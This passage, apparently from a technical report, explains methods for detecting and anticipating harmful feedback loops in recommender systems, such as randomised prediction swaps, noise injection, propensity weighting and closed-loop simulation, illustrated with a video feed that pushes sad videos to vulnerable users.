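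3. After the last trial, a statistical test compares the two sets of changes. If they differ by more than chance would readily explain, the method raises an alarm.

Swapping the forced predictions separates the model's influence from other causes of drift. A recession, for example, may change who applies for loans, but that change is unlikely to reverse each time the predictions do.

By default, the experiments used 100,000 cases, a trial length of 1,000, windows of 100 cases at each end, and a significance level of 0.01. Longer trials detected more loops because each loop had more time to develop. Detection became much worse if other sudden changes came more often than the labels swapped. Someone using the method on live data would need to know roughly how fast both the loop and the outside world were changing, which is much of what they are trying to find out.

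When there was no loop, the method raised an alarm in 0% to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this promising, but the upper end is far above the 1% that a significance level of 0.01 would suggest. At a 20% rate, a team that checked 100 signals, ten of them with real loops, would expect 18 false alarms from the other 90.

ADWIN, a conventional detector, often picked up the drift but could not identify whether the model had caused it. DDM, another conventional detector, monitors for rising errors and failed in every scenario, because the loop can make predictions more accurate.

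The main obstacle to using CheckerBoard on a live platform is the amount of traffic it requires. The next table shows its detection rates when a simple classifier that caused drift handled the remaining cases. The coarse pattern split the feature into two ranges, and the finer one split it into four.

| Cases given forced predictions | Loops detected, coarse pattern | Loops detected, finer pattern |
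|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |
| 1% | 2% | 0% |

With half of the traffic, the method was no more likely to raise an alarm than it sometimes was without a loop. This was partly because the ordinary classifier quickly pushed the data into a stable state, which left no further change to detect. A loop that has finished sorting people would be similarly hard to find.

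The method also failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent, which suggests it may struggle with rare harms. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with a known loop, so they added artificial loops to existing datasets.

A ranked feed doesn't assign videos to one of two classes, so the test would have to control exposure instead, for example by moving a category up the ranking for some users and down for others, then swapping the two groups. It would compare completion rates at the start and end of each period, rather than the kinds of cases that arrive. It would also need gaps between periods, because habits do not reset when the groups swap. After the sleep-reminder campaign on the Chinese video platform, late-night use stayed higher for eight weeks. Pushing sad videos at people known to be in low mood would be unethical, so the test would have to use harmless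 categories or only reduce exposure.

### Adding a little noise to the scores

An older method, from *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013), disturbs the system much less. It adds a small random amount to each prediction before the system uses it, then checks whether the next round of predictions moves in the same direction. The noise is unrelated to everything else, so it can affect later predictions only through feedback. Engineers do not need to know how the loop works, which is useful when many models feed into one another.

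If feedback is linear, its strength is the slope of the next prediction against the noise. In Hardt's watch-time example, this slope is *b*, the share of a video's predicted watch time that becomes real watch time. Unlike Hardt's method of estimating *b*, this one still works if video quality changes in the meantime, because the change makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The precision of the feedback estimate depends on how large the added noise is relative to the natural variation in predictions. Suppose engineers can forecast the next prediction with a typical error of 0.5 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100,000 independent predictions, they could estimate the slope to within about 0.03. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains that more noise makes feedback easier to measure but makes the live predictions worse.

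Wager and colleagues tried the method on about 100,000 historical records from a search engine's classifier. They added artificial feedback to the records and recovered its shape fairly well, even though the feedback violated one of the method's assumptions. The pilot therefore did not find a natural loop in a live system.

The method is convenient for a video feed because it works on scores, which the ranker already produces. Ranking can make the feedback change abruptly, but the method allows for these jumps if engineers know roughly where to expect them. A platform could also estimate the slope separately for sad videos shown to surveyed users in low mood. A steep slope would be evidence that the system is reinforcing its own predictions for those users, but would not establish whether they were harmed.

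### Using logged predictions as inputs

Platforms can learn more from existing logs if they keep the predictions alongside the responses. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proposes training a second model on these logs to predict a person's response from their features and the first model's prediction about them. If this works, analysts can estimate how the response would change if the prediction were different but the person's features stayed the same.

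The loop is hard to detect because a model normally gives the same prediction whenever it receives the same features. Suppose it predicts a 60% completion rate for everyone with a history of sad videos and 50% for everyone else. If the first group does finish more, we can't tell from the logs alone whether its members like the videos more or whether the higher prediction put the videos in a better position. A second model can fit the data perfectly with either explanation.

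Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations that can separate the two:

- The predictions contain some randomness, so similar people receive different predictions.
- The first model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and behaviour, so its predictions vary in ways that people's underlying tendencies do not.
- The predictions come in discrete steps, so people just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike but are treated differently.

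The second and third also require assumptions about how the effects of features and predictions combine, for example that the prediction's effect adds to the effect of the person's features instead of depending on those features. Randomness needs fewer assumptions and is probably the safest choice for a platform that can tolerate it.

In experiments with census data and simulated feedback, even a small amount of noise was enough. Without noise or another of the three conditions, the second model performed worse with the predictions included than without them. Logging everything therefore does not guarantee a correct answer.

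The cutoff approach suits a feed that sends the 20 highest-scoring videos. The 20th and 21st videos may have almost identical scores, but the user sees only the 20th. A platform could compare what users watch in the week after a sad video narrowly makes the list with what they watch in the week after one narrowly misses it. The result would apply only to videos near the cutoff, and those at the top of the list might have a larger effect.

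The theory also assumes that predictions do not change people's features and that one person's prediction does not affect anyone else. Both assumptions are doubtful on a video platform, where recommendations change users' viewing histories and users share videos with friends. The approach is better suited to measuring the immediate effect of a high score than to reconstructing how a loop developed over months.

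### Classifying drift by its cause

Detecting drift is of limited use without knowing which part of the process changed. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) divide drift into five types by cause. They simulated each type and measured whether the inputs changed, whether the relation between inputs and outcome appeared to change, and whether a classifier lost accuracy. The examples in the table apply these types to the video app, with later low mood as the outcome.

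| Type of drift | Example | Inputs | Apparent relation to outcome | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous: an outside input changes | More teenagers join the app | Change | Changes | Low to moderate |
| Endogenous: one variable affects another differently | The ranker sends more sad videos to people who finish them | Change | Changes | Moderate to high |
| Confounder: a shared cause changes | A recession makes people unhappier and keener on sad videos | Change | Changes | Moderate |
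| Target: the outcome responds differently to its causes | The same viewing starts to affect mood more | No change | Changes | Moderate to high |
| Structural: a causal link appears or disappears | A new night-time alert makes sad videos cost people sleep | Varies | Varies | Varies |

The loop in the worked example is endogenous drift, because the link between a person's taste and their exposure changes. Target drift is the most worrying kind for safety monitoring, because an alarm that checks only what people watch, like the stability index, would not detect it. A platform has to measure the outcome to find it.

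The signatures are less useful for telling the first three types apart, because all three change both the inputs and their apparent relation to the outcome. A growing teenage audience, a loop and a recession could therefore look much the same on a dashboard. Barboza and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough. Even all three together would often leave the cause uncertain, so randomised slices and holdbacks are worth using despite their drawbacks.

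### Tracking what the model relies on

Barboza and colleagues also found that drift can be hard to detect when a classifier relies on inputs that are consequences of the outcome. In one of their simulated systems, the classifier used such inputs as a shortcut, so its accuracy barely fell when the real causes of the outcome changed. Accuracy dropped sharply when the link between the outcome and one of these inputs disappeared. A distress detector that relied on late-night viewing could lose accuracy in the same way if the app introduced a night-time limit.

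Platforms can watch for this loop by regularly measuring how much the ranking relies on each predicted signal. They could save 10,000 old requests with their candidate videos and run every new version of the model on them. For each request, they would shuffle one prediction, such as whether the viewer will finish the video, among the candidates and count how many of the top 20 videos change. If shuffling predicted finishes replaced an average of six of the 20 at launch but 11 six months later, the ranking would have become more dependent on that signal. Using the same requests each time keeps changes in the audience or the supply of videos from affecting the count.

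This check can miss reliance on signals that overlap. If predicted watch time carries nearly the same information as predicted finishes, shuffling only one of them may change little, so engineers should also shuffle related signals together. They should repeat the count for different groups of users, because a model can rely heavily on a signal for a few people but little on average. A log of manual changes to the ranking weights also helps. At Facebook, reliance on angry reactions changed because staff changed the weight given to those reactions, which no analysis of users could have explained.

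### Late, missing and rare outcomes

Monitoring a harmful outcome takes time. If people report lasting low mood three months after viewing, daily updates will have raised sad videos to 83% of the group's feed two months before the first reports. A weekly question about mood would give an earlier warning, but the answers are another proxy, and the platform would need to check them against the later reports.

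Some outcomes go unrecorded because people leave the app. If half of the vulnerable group quit after 20 updates, the chance that someone who finished a sad video belonged to the group would fall from 74.5% to 59%, and the problem would appear to have eased. To correct for this, the platform could contact a random sample of people who had left.

Acting on warnings also changes the data, because a correct prediction of risk looks like a false alarm once the platform has helped the user. Feng and colleagues (2023) simulated six ways of monitoring a model that affects its own data, using three criteria and two sources of data, and found that the choice among them mattered (*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*).

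Checking more often produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. CheckerBoard avoids this by testing only once, after all the trials, but a platform would want to test continuously. It could use a sequential test, which limits the false-alarm rate over the whole period, though each alarm would then require stronger evidence. It could also respond to a first alarm by collecting fresh data, and act only if the new data confirm the alarm.

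Detecting a difference in the rate of a rare harm takes far more people than detecting one in a common behaviour. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a sample-size formula for tests that assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes, an approach meant mainly for use before launch. Each group needs about 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²)/(2*d*²) cases, where *s* is the sum of the two outcome rates and *d* is the difference between them. Distinguishing completion rates of 60% and 50% takes about 190 views per group. Distinguishing 12 cases of serious harm per 10,000 people from 10 takes about 211,000 people per group, and even then the test would detect the difference only about half the time.

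Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available data. They tested the method on data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommendations at random positions on the page. In the men's section, position had a tiny effect on clicks. The test detected this effect in the full data but in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 recommendations.

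Small vulnerable groups make this harder. If the group in the worked example were 0.5% of users instead of 10%, a random survey of 5,000 people would include only about 25 of them. Over two weeks, the randomised slice would show them about 28 sad videos in total, and the margin of error for their completion rate would be around 18 percentage points, too wide for the platform to tell whether their tastes had changed.

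The platform would do better to survey extra people whose feeds have become dominated by one theme, along with a random sample for comparison, and then weight the answers to match the whole audience. These answers would be sensitive, so the platform would need to keep them out of the ranking system. Otherwise, a model trained on watch time could use reports of unhappiness to predict who will keep watching.

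## Anticipating the loop in offline evaluation

Monitoring can reveal a loop only after it has begun to change what people see. Offline evaluation happens earlier, on logged or simulated data, so it could prevent some of those changes. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes it as the dominant way of testing recommenders in research. But few offline tests include retraining. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested offline without updating the model. They also searched for work on reducing bias in feedback loops and found only 24 papers that tested a remedy over repeated rounds, in simulations or on live users.

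### Why a held-out test passes every update

In a standard held-out test, engineers train a model on the earlier part of a log and check how well it predicts the responses in the later part. The log contains only responses to what the old system showed, and the test evaluates predictions only one step ahead.

In the sad-video example, sad videos shown to the vulnerable group make up only 0.2% of the launch log. A model that predicts a 50% chance of finishing for every view has a mean squared error of 0.25. A model that has learned that the group finishes 60% of sad videos has an error of 0.24998. The test correctly ranks the second model as better, but the difference of 0.00002 doesn't indicate that sad videos will fill 44% of the group's feed after 20 updates.

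Measuring completion rates instead would not help much. The first update raises the group's completion rate from 50.20% to 50.24%, which looks like a small improvement. Every later update also raises it, so a rule that blocked only updates that lowered completion would never block any of them. The largest single increase, which comes when sad videos make up about half of the group's feed, is less than half a percentage point for the group and less than 0.05 points for the whole app.

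Adding a measure of harm to the log would not solve the problem either. Even if the platform knew which users later reported low mood, the chance that a finished sad video came from the group would still be 11.8% in the launch data, whichever model the engineers were testing. The later figure of 74.5% depends on exposure that has not happened yet.

Engineers who rely on logs can also misjudge a model's immediate accuracy. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) tested this with film ratings in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They started from a complete set, so they could calculate true accuracy, and revealed about 5% of the ratings in a pattern that imitated real rating habits. People mostly rate films they like, so low ratings were scarce in this sample. The table compares two artificial models that make the same number of mistakes, but of different sizes.

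| Model's mistake | True average error, in stars | Error on revealed ratings | Error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts five stars for some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicts five stars for some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The wrong model scores much better on the ordinary test because its worst mistakes are about films that people rarely rate. A video platform could likewise miss a model's mistakes about videos that would upset people who have hardly seen any like them.

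### Inverse propensity weighting

The last column of the table uses inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to responses that the log under-represents. A propensity is the probability that the log would contain a given response. When the system chooses what to show, this is the probability that it would show that item to that user. To estimate how a new system would perform, engineers calculate

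*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ [*q*(*a* | *x*) / *p*(*a* | *x*)] × *r*

over the *n* logged recommendations. Here *x* is the user and situation, *a* is the item shown, *r* is the recorded response, *p* is the old system's probability of showing the item, and *q* is the new system's.

Suppose the log has 10,000 views by the vulnerable group under the launch feed, and engineers want to know how often the group would finish videos if 44% of its feed were sad videos.

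| | Views | Finished | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad videos | 200 | 120 | 2% | 44% | 22 | 2,640 |
| Other videos | 9,800 | 4,900 | 98% | 56% | 0.57 | 2,800 |

The weighted finishes add up to 5,440, or 54.4% of 10,000. That is the correct completion rate for the new feed, although no one in the log received that feed. The response *r* could also be an answer to a survey question about mood, if the platform had asked one.

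The method fails for items that the old system never showed. Schnabel and colleagues assume that every user-item pair has some chance of appearing in the data. A feed that always sends the 20 highest-scoring videos gives every other video a probability of zero, and weighting cannot recover responses to videos that users never saw. A randomised slice fixes this for every video in its pool, provided that the platform logs the probabilities.

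High variance is a problem even when the probabilities are above zero. In the example, 200 sad videos have to represent 4,400. The margin of error is about ±4.7 percentage points, compared with ±1 point if the platform had run the new feed and recorded 10,000 views. Reaching ±1 point from the logs would take about 23 times as many logged views.

A common remedy is clipping, which caps the weights. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) notes that this greatly reduces variance but almost certainly introduces bias. With a cap of 10 in the example, the margin of error shrinks to about ±2 points, but the estimate falls to 40%. The engineers would conclude that the new feed lowers completion when it actually raises it. A "doubly robust" estimate starts from a model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct errors in those predictions. If the predictions were accurate, it would cut the margin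 to about ±3 points without the bias.

Ranked lists make the variance much worse because the weight depends on the probability of the whole list. If a new system is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices in a list, the weight for that list is 1.2^20, or about 38. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (Iguchi and Kishimoto, 2026) discusses ways to reduce the variance by weighting only the parts of a list that affect each response. Its estimator is unbiased if the engineers know how each user browses, but a platform would normally have to guess this from the same logs.

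*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) made it possible to check such estimates against real outcomes. For seven days in 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN randomly switched between choosing items at random and choosing them with a learning algorithm. In the campaign that covered all items, the click rate was 0.35% for random selection and 0.50% for the algorithm. Researchers can use the log from one system to estimate the other's click rate, then compare the estimate with the measured rate.

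That check still covers only one step. Engineers can use weighting to evaluate a feed only if they can specify that feed, and the round-20 model does not exist at launch because it will be trained on data from earlier rounds. The 44% in the example came from an assumed update rule rather than the log.

Engineers could treat a whole sequence of recommendations as one choice and multiply the weights of its steps. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) explains that the variance of such methods generally grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. If each day's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average squared weight is 1.25 after one day, 87 after 20 days and about 800 after 30, and the amount of data required grows roughly in proportion. Efficient methods exist for systems whose data record every condition that carries effects from one period to the next,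 but on a video platform those conditions may include the user's mood.

### Whether offline scores predict performance after launch

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) compared eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. In the larger environments, each recommender first trained on 100,000 ratings of randomly chosen items, then repeatedly made recommendations, collected ratings and retrained from scratch. The offline measures were prediction error and nDCG, a score for how well a system orders items, where 1 is perfect. Success after launch was measured by the average rating users gave to recommended items.

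The offline scores predicted success in all six environments, but beyond a certain point, a better nDCG brought little improvement in ratings.

The exceptions matter more for feedback loops. One recommender, TopPop, showed everyone the items with the highest average ratings. Its nDCG was very close to that of random recommendations, yet its users ended up giving much higher ratings. In that environment, seeing a topic made users like it more. Average liking for each topic began at about 3 on a five-point scale, and by the end of TopPop's run it exceeded 4.5 for two topics. When Krauth and colleagues switched off changes in taste, TopPop did no better than random recommendations. TopPop had raised ratings by changing users' tastes, which the offline scores could not reveal. Monitoring the ratings would not have raised an alarm either, because they improved.

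Another recommender, a neural network called AutoRec, barely beat random recommendations at the first step. After training on responses to its own recommendations, it quickly caught up with the best systems. A one-step test can therefore be misleading about a model's performance even when its users never change.

Starting from randomly chosen ratings gave the offline scores an easy test, because real logs are biased. Krauth (2022) examined biased starting data in a doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, and found that the bias distorted the scores but left the order of the recommenders stable. A stable order helps a team pick the most accurate of several models, but it is less useful for anticipating harm, because all of the models might develop the same loop and their order would not reveal it.

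A live experiment at OTTO, a German online shop, supports the more optimistic finding over a short period. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) trained one model that could trade clicks against purchases, and showed each of five settings to a fifth of users. Over two weeks and 26.5 million impressions, a 1% improvement in the offline measure for clicks was associated with a 0.9% higher click rate and a 0.2% lower chance that a click led to a purchase. The shop could detect this decline because it recorded purchases, but the experiment would have looked like a success if the harm had been to something it didn't record, such as customers' sleep.

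The position paper *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) is more pessimistic. It argues that simple offline measures often correlate poorly with live results, that weighting methods depend on assumptions real platforms cannot meet, and that simulation is the better option. The case for simulation is even stronger for feedback loops, because neither simple offline measures nor weighting methods include later rounds of the loop.

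### Removing the loop from the training data

Another approach is to correct the data before each retraining. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes a method for this called causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL).

CAFL is based on a model in which past responses affect the next recommendations only through the system's current estimate of users' preferences. The platform has that estimate, so it can calculate how likely it was to make each recommendation. CAFL weights each response by the inverse of this probability, so that the training data resemble responses to random recommendations. Engineers can use it with any recommender that learns by minimising a loss, because it changes only the weights in the loss.

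The simplest version requires that the system could have shown any set of items to any set of users at every step. Most feeds break this condition, for example by never showing the same video twice. Krauth, Wang and Jordan therefore derive a version that allows for zero probabilities at some steps, under three assumptions:

- Recommending an item to one user does not affect ratings of other items, or other users' ratings, at the same step.
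- The way a user would rate an item does not change over time.
- Every user has some chance of receiving every item at one step or another.

The assumption that ratings stay constant is the most troubling one here, because it rules out users who come to like sad videos by watching them. The paper suggests adding a model of how preferences change, but that model would have to be accurate.

CAFL also needs a full record of what determined each recommendation. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a recommender necessarily has access to this information, so engineers could in principle adjust for all of it. In practice, they might overlook a factor, such as a colleague's manual boost to sports videos during a tournament.

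All of the evidence for CAFL comes from simulations. In one with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings by 9%, from 2.001 to 1.818, while the best earlier correction reduced it to 1.896. In two other simulated environments, CAFL was more accurate than uncorrected retraining, but a model trained on randomly chosen items usually did better than CAFL.

CAFL made users' recommendations less similar in an environment based on film ratings but more similar in the one that Chaney and colleagues had designed. Training on random items also made them more similar there, which suggests that feedback had been keeping users' recommendations different.

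CAFL would do little in the sad-video example, because the system's estimates are already correct. The group does finish 60% of sad videos, and data from random recommendations would confirm it. A feed that keeps giving more space to whatever each person finishes most would still fill with sad videos. CAFL addresses loops driven by mistaken estimates, so a loop driven by an accurate estimate of a vulnerable person's behaviour requires a change in what the system optimises or a limit on exposure.

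### Randomising predictions before launch

A team can also test directly whether predictions affect outcomes while it is still collecting data to train a model. Gower-Winter and Krempl's method for this is Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, or OPAB. For each case, the team chooses one of two predictions at random, acts on it and records the outcome. It then compares outcomes between the two groups with a standard statistical test, usually chi-squared. Choosing at random keeps the team from mistaking existing differences between people for effects of the prediction.

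The sample-size formula given earlier, 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²)/(2*d*²), gives the number of people the test needs in each group. Suppose 1.0% of people suffer a harm under one prediction and 1.2% under the other. The sum of the rates, *s*, is 0.022 and the difference, *d*, is 0.002, so each group needs about 20,900 people.

A test of that size has only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect, because the formula gives the size at which the expected result falls exactly on the significance threshold. For an 80% chance, the team has to replace 3.84 with about 7.85, which gives 42,700 people per group. In a test that large, the group with the higher rate would have about 85 more cases of harm than the other.

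If only a tenth of users were susceptible to the same effect, the average difference would be a tenth as large, and the test would need roughly 100 times as many people. A team that could identify the susceptible users in advance could test them alone, but these are the people it has most reason to protect. An effect that helps some users and hurts others could average out to zero, and Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that OPAB cannot rule out an influence of this kind. They also assume that outcomes arrive promptly and are recorded accurately, but neither is likely when the outcome is lasting low mood.

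Their ZOZOTOWN case study used an item's random position, on the left or right of the page, in place of the prediction. They found a small effect on clicks in the men's section (*p* = 0.014) but no sign of one in the women's section (*p* = 0.87). The women's section had nearly twice as much data, so they would very probably have detected an effect as large as the men's.

Saito and colleagues report that about 0.5% of randomly chosen recommendations in the men's section led to a click. Gower-Winter and Krempl give 0.05%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. At the 0.5% rate, the reported effect size implies a gap in click rate of about 0.06 percentage points between left and right. This gap was detected in only 9% of samples of 10,000.

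Discarding most of the non-clicks, so that clicks made up half of the data, raised the detection rate in samples of 1,000 from 5% to 23%. But a shop with a click rate of 0.5% has to show about 100,000 recommendations to collect the 500 clicks in a balanced sample of that size.

OPAB tests one link in a loop. If sad videos do no harm, as in the original worked example, a test with low mood as the outcome should correctly find no effect, but finishing sad videos would still become a strong sign of low mood after launch. If the videos do cause harm, OPAB might measure the effect of a given amount of exposure, but not how much retraining would increase that exposure.

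### A closed-loop test that another team could repeat

A closed-loop test simulates the later rounds before any real user reaches them. Stoecker and colleagues found a shortage of shared simulators, so a team should publish its response rules and settings along with its results. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate signals. These should include everything the ranker predicts, such as finishing, liking and rewatching, along with each signal's current link to the harm, estimated from a survey. Weak links have to stay on the list. In the worked example, the decisive signal raised the chance that a user was in the vulnerable group only from 10% to 11.8%.
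2. Choose a range of user responses. The range should cover how strongly a vulnerable group prefers a theme, how often people accept recommendations, whether tastes grow or fade with exposure, and who leaves.
3. Recommend, respond and retrain for many rounds, with the ranker that the team intends to launch.
4. After every round, measure each group's exposure, the signal's association with the harm, and the model's reliance on the signal.
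5. Before the first run, write down the result that would stop the launch.

Park and colleagues' data pipeline is a useful starting point for the third step. It divides a real log into periods. In each period, a set fraction of a user's new activity comes from the recommendations, and the rest comes from what that user really did at the time. The total amount of activity stays realistic, and the team can vary the fraction.

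Each run also needs a comparison. One option is a model that never retrains, as in a frozen holdback. Krauth, Wang and Jordan instead use a "shadow" model that learns only from random recommendations, and define the effect of feedback as the difference between the two models' results. In the sad-video example, both models would sort people in much the same way, so a team that compared against the shadow model alone could miss the problem.

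The table shows why one set of assumptions is not enough. The only assumption that changes is the ratio of the group's completion rate for sad videos to its rate for all other videos. The last column uses the assumption from an earlier variant of the example that each sad video watched per day adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk of lasting low mood.

| Completion ratio | Sad videos in group's feed, 7 rounds | Sad videos in group's feed, 20 rounds | Finished sad videos that came from the group, 20 rounds | Added yearly risk at that exposure |
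|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4% | 12% | 42% | 2.4 points |
| 1.2 | 7% | 44% | 75% | 8.8 points |
| 1.3 | 11% | 80% | 85% | 15.9 points |

The team can forecast only that sad videos will make up between 12% and 80% of the group's feed. Reporting just the middle figure would hide this uncertainty. The injury estimates in the last column are even less certain because the effect on mood is assumed. A team without experimental evidence of that effect should report exposure and leave the injury column blank.

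*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that small errors in simulated users compound. If the true ratio is 1.25 and the team assumes 1.2, the forecast for the first round is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but by round 20 the true share is 64% and the forecast is 44%. The paper recommends testing simulators as models in their own right, for example by checking their calibration and whether their output resembles real data. A team could start its simulation from last year's log and check whether it reproduces this year's feeds.

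Some newer simulators use language models to simulate users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives its simulated users a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on what they have seen. These users may produce plausible viewing histories, but a team would still need evidence that they tire of sad videos, or seek them out, at the rate people do.

A stopping rule might be that sad videos must not exceed 10% of any surveyed group's feed. Runs with ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 would break this rule in rounds 18, 10 and 7. With a ratio of 1.02, the share would be only 3% after 20 rounds and would not pass 10% until round 86. The test therefore has to cover at least as many rounds as the system will run before its next full review. If a theme like cooking breaks the rule, this should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic veto.

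A team that adds a safeguard should rerun the whole simulation. Stoecker and colleagues cite simulations in which methods for reducing bias worked at first but failed in later rounds. Krauth and colleagues argued in 2020 that good results in simulation do not justify claims about real platforms, but that failure in simulation is a strong warning.

The next step is a small staged launch that narrows the range. The team could survey 5,000 volunteers about their mood beforehand and give them a separate model, so that other users' data do not dilute the loop. If about 500 volunteers report low mood and each sees 400 videos a day, that group would view sad videos about 4,000 times on the first day. This is enough to distinguish completion rates of 55%, 60% and 65%, even if views by the same person are somewhat similar.

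After a week of daily updates, the team can compare the share in the group's feed with the forecasts of 4%, 7% and 11%. A share of 11% would break the stopping rule, and the team should end the launch even if completion rates have improved. If the share is near 4%, the team can continue but should keep the higher forecasts for later rounds, because tastes may take longer than a week to change. Before each expansion, the team should rerun the simulation with the measured completion rates, and keep the runs in which tastes grow with exposure until the live data rule them out.
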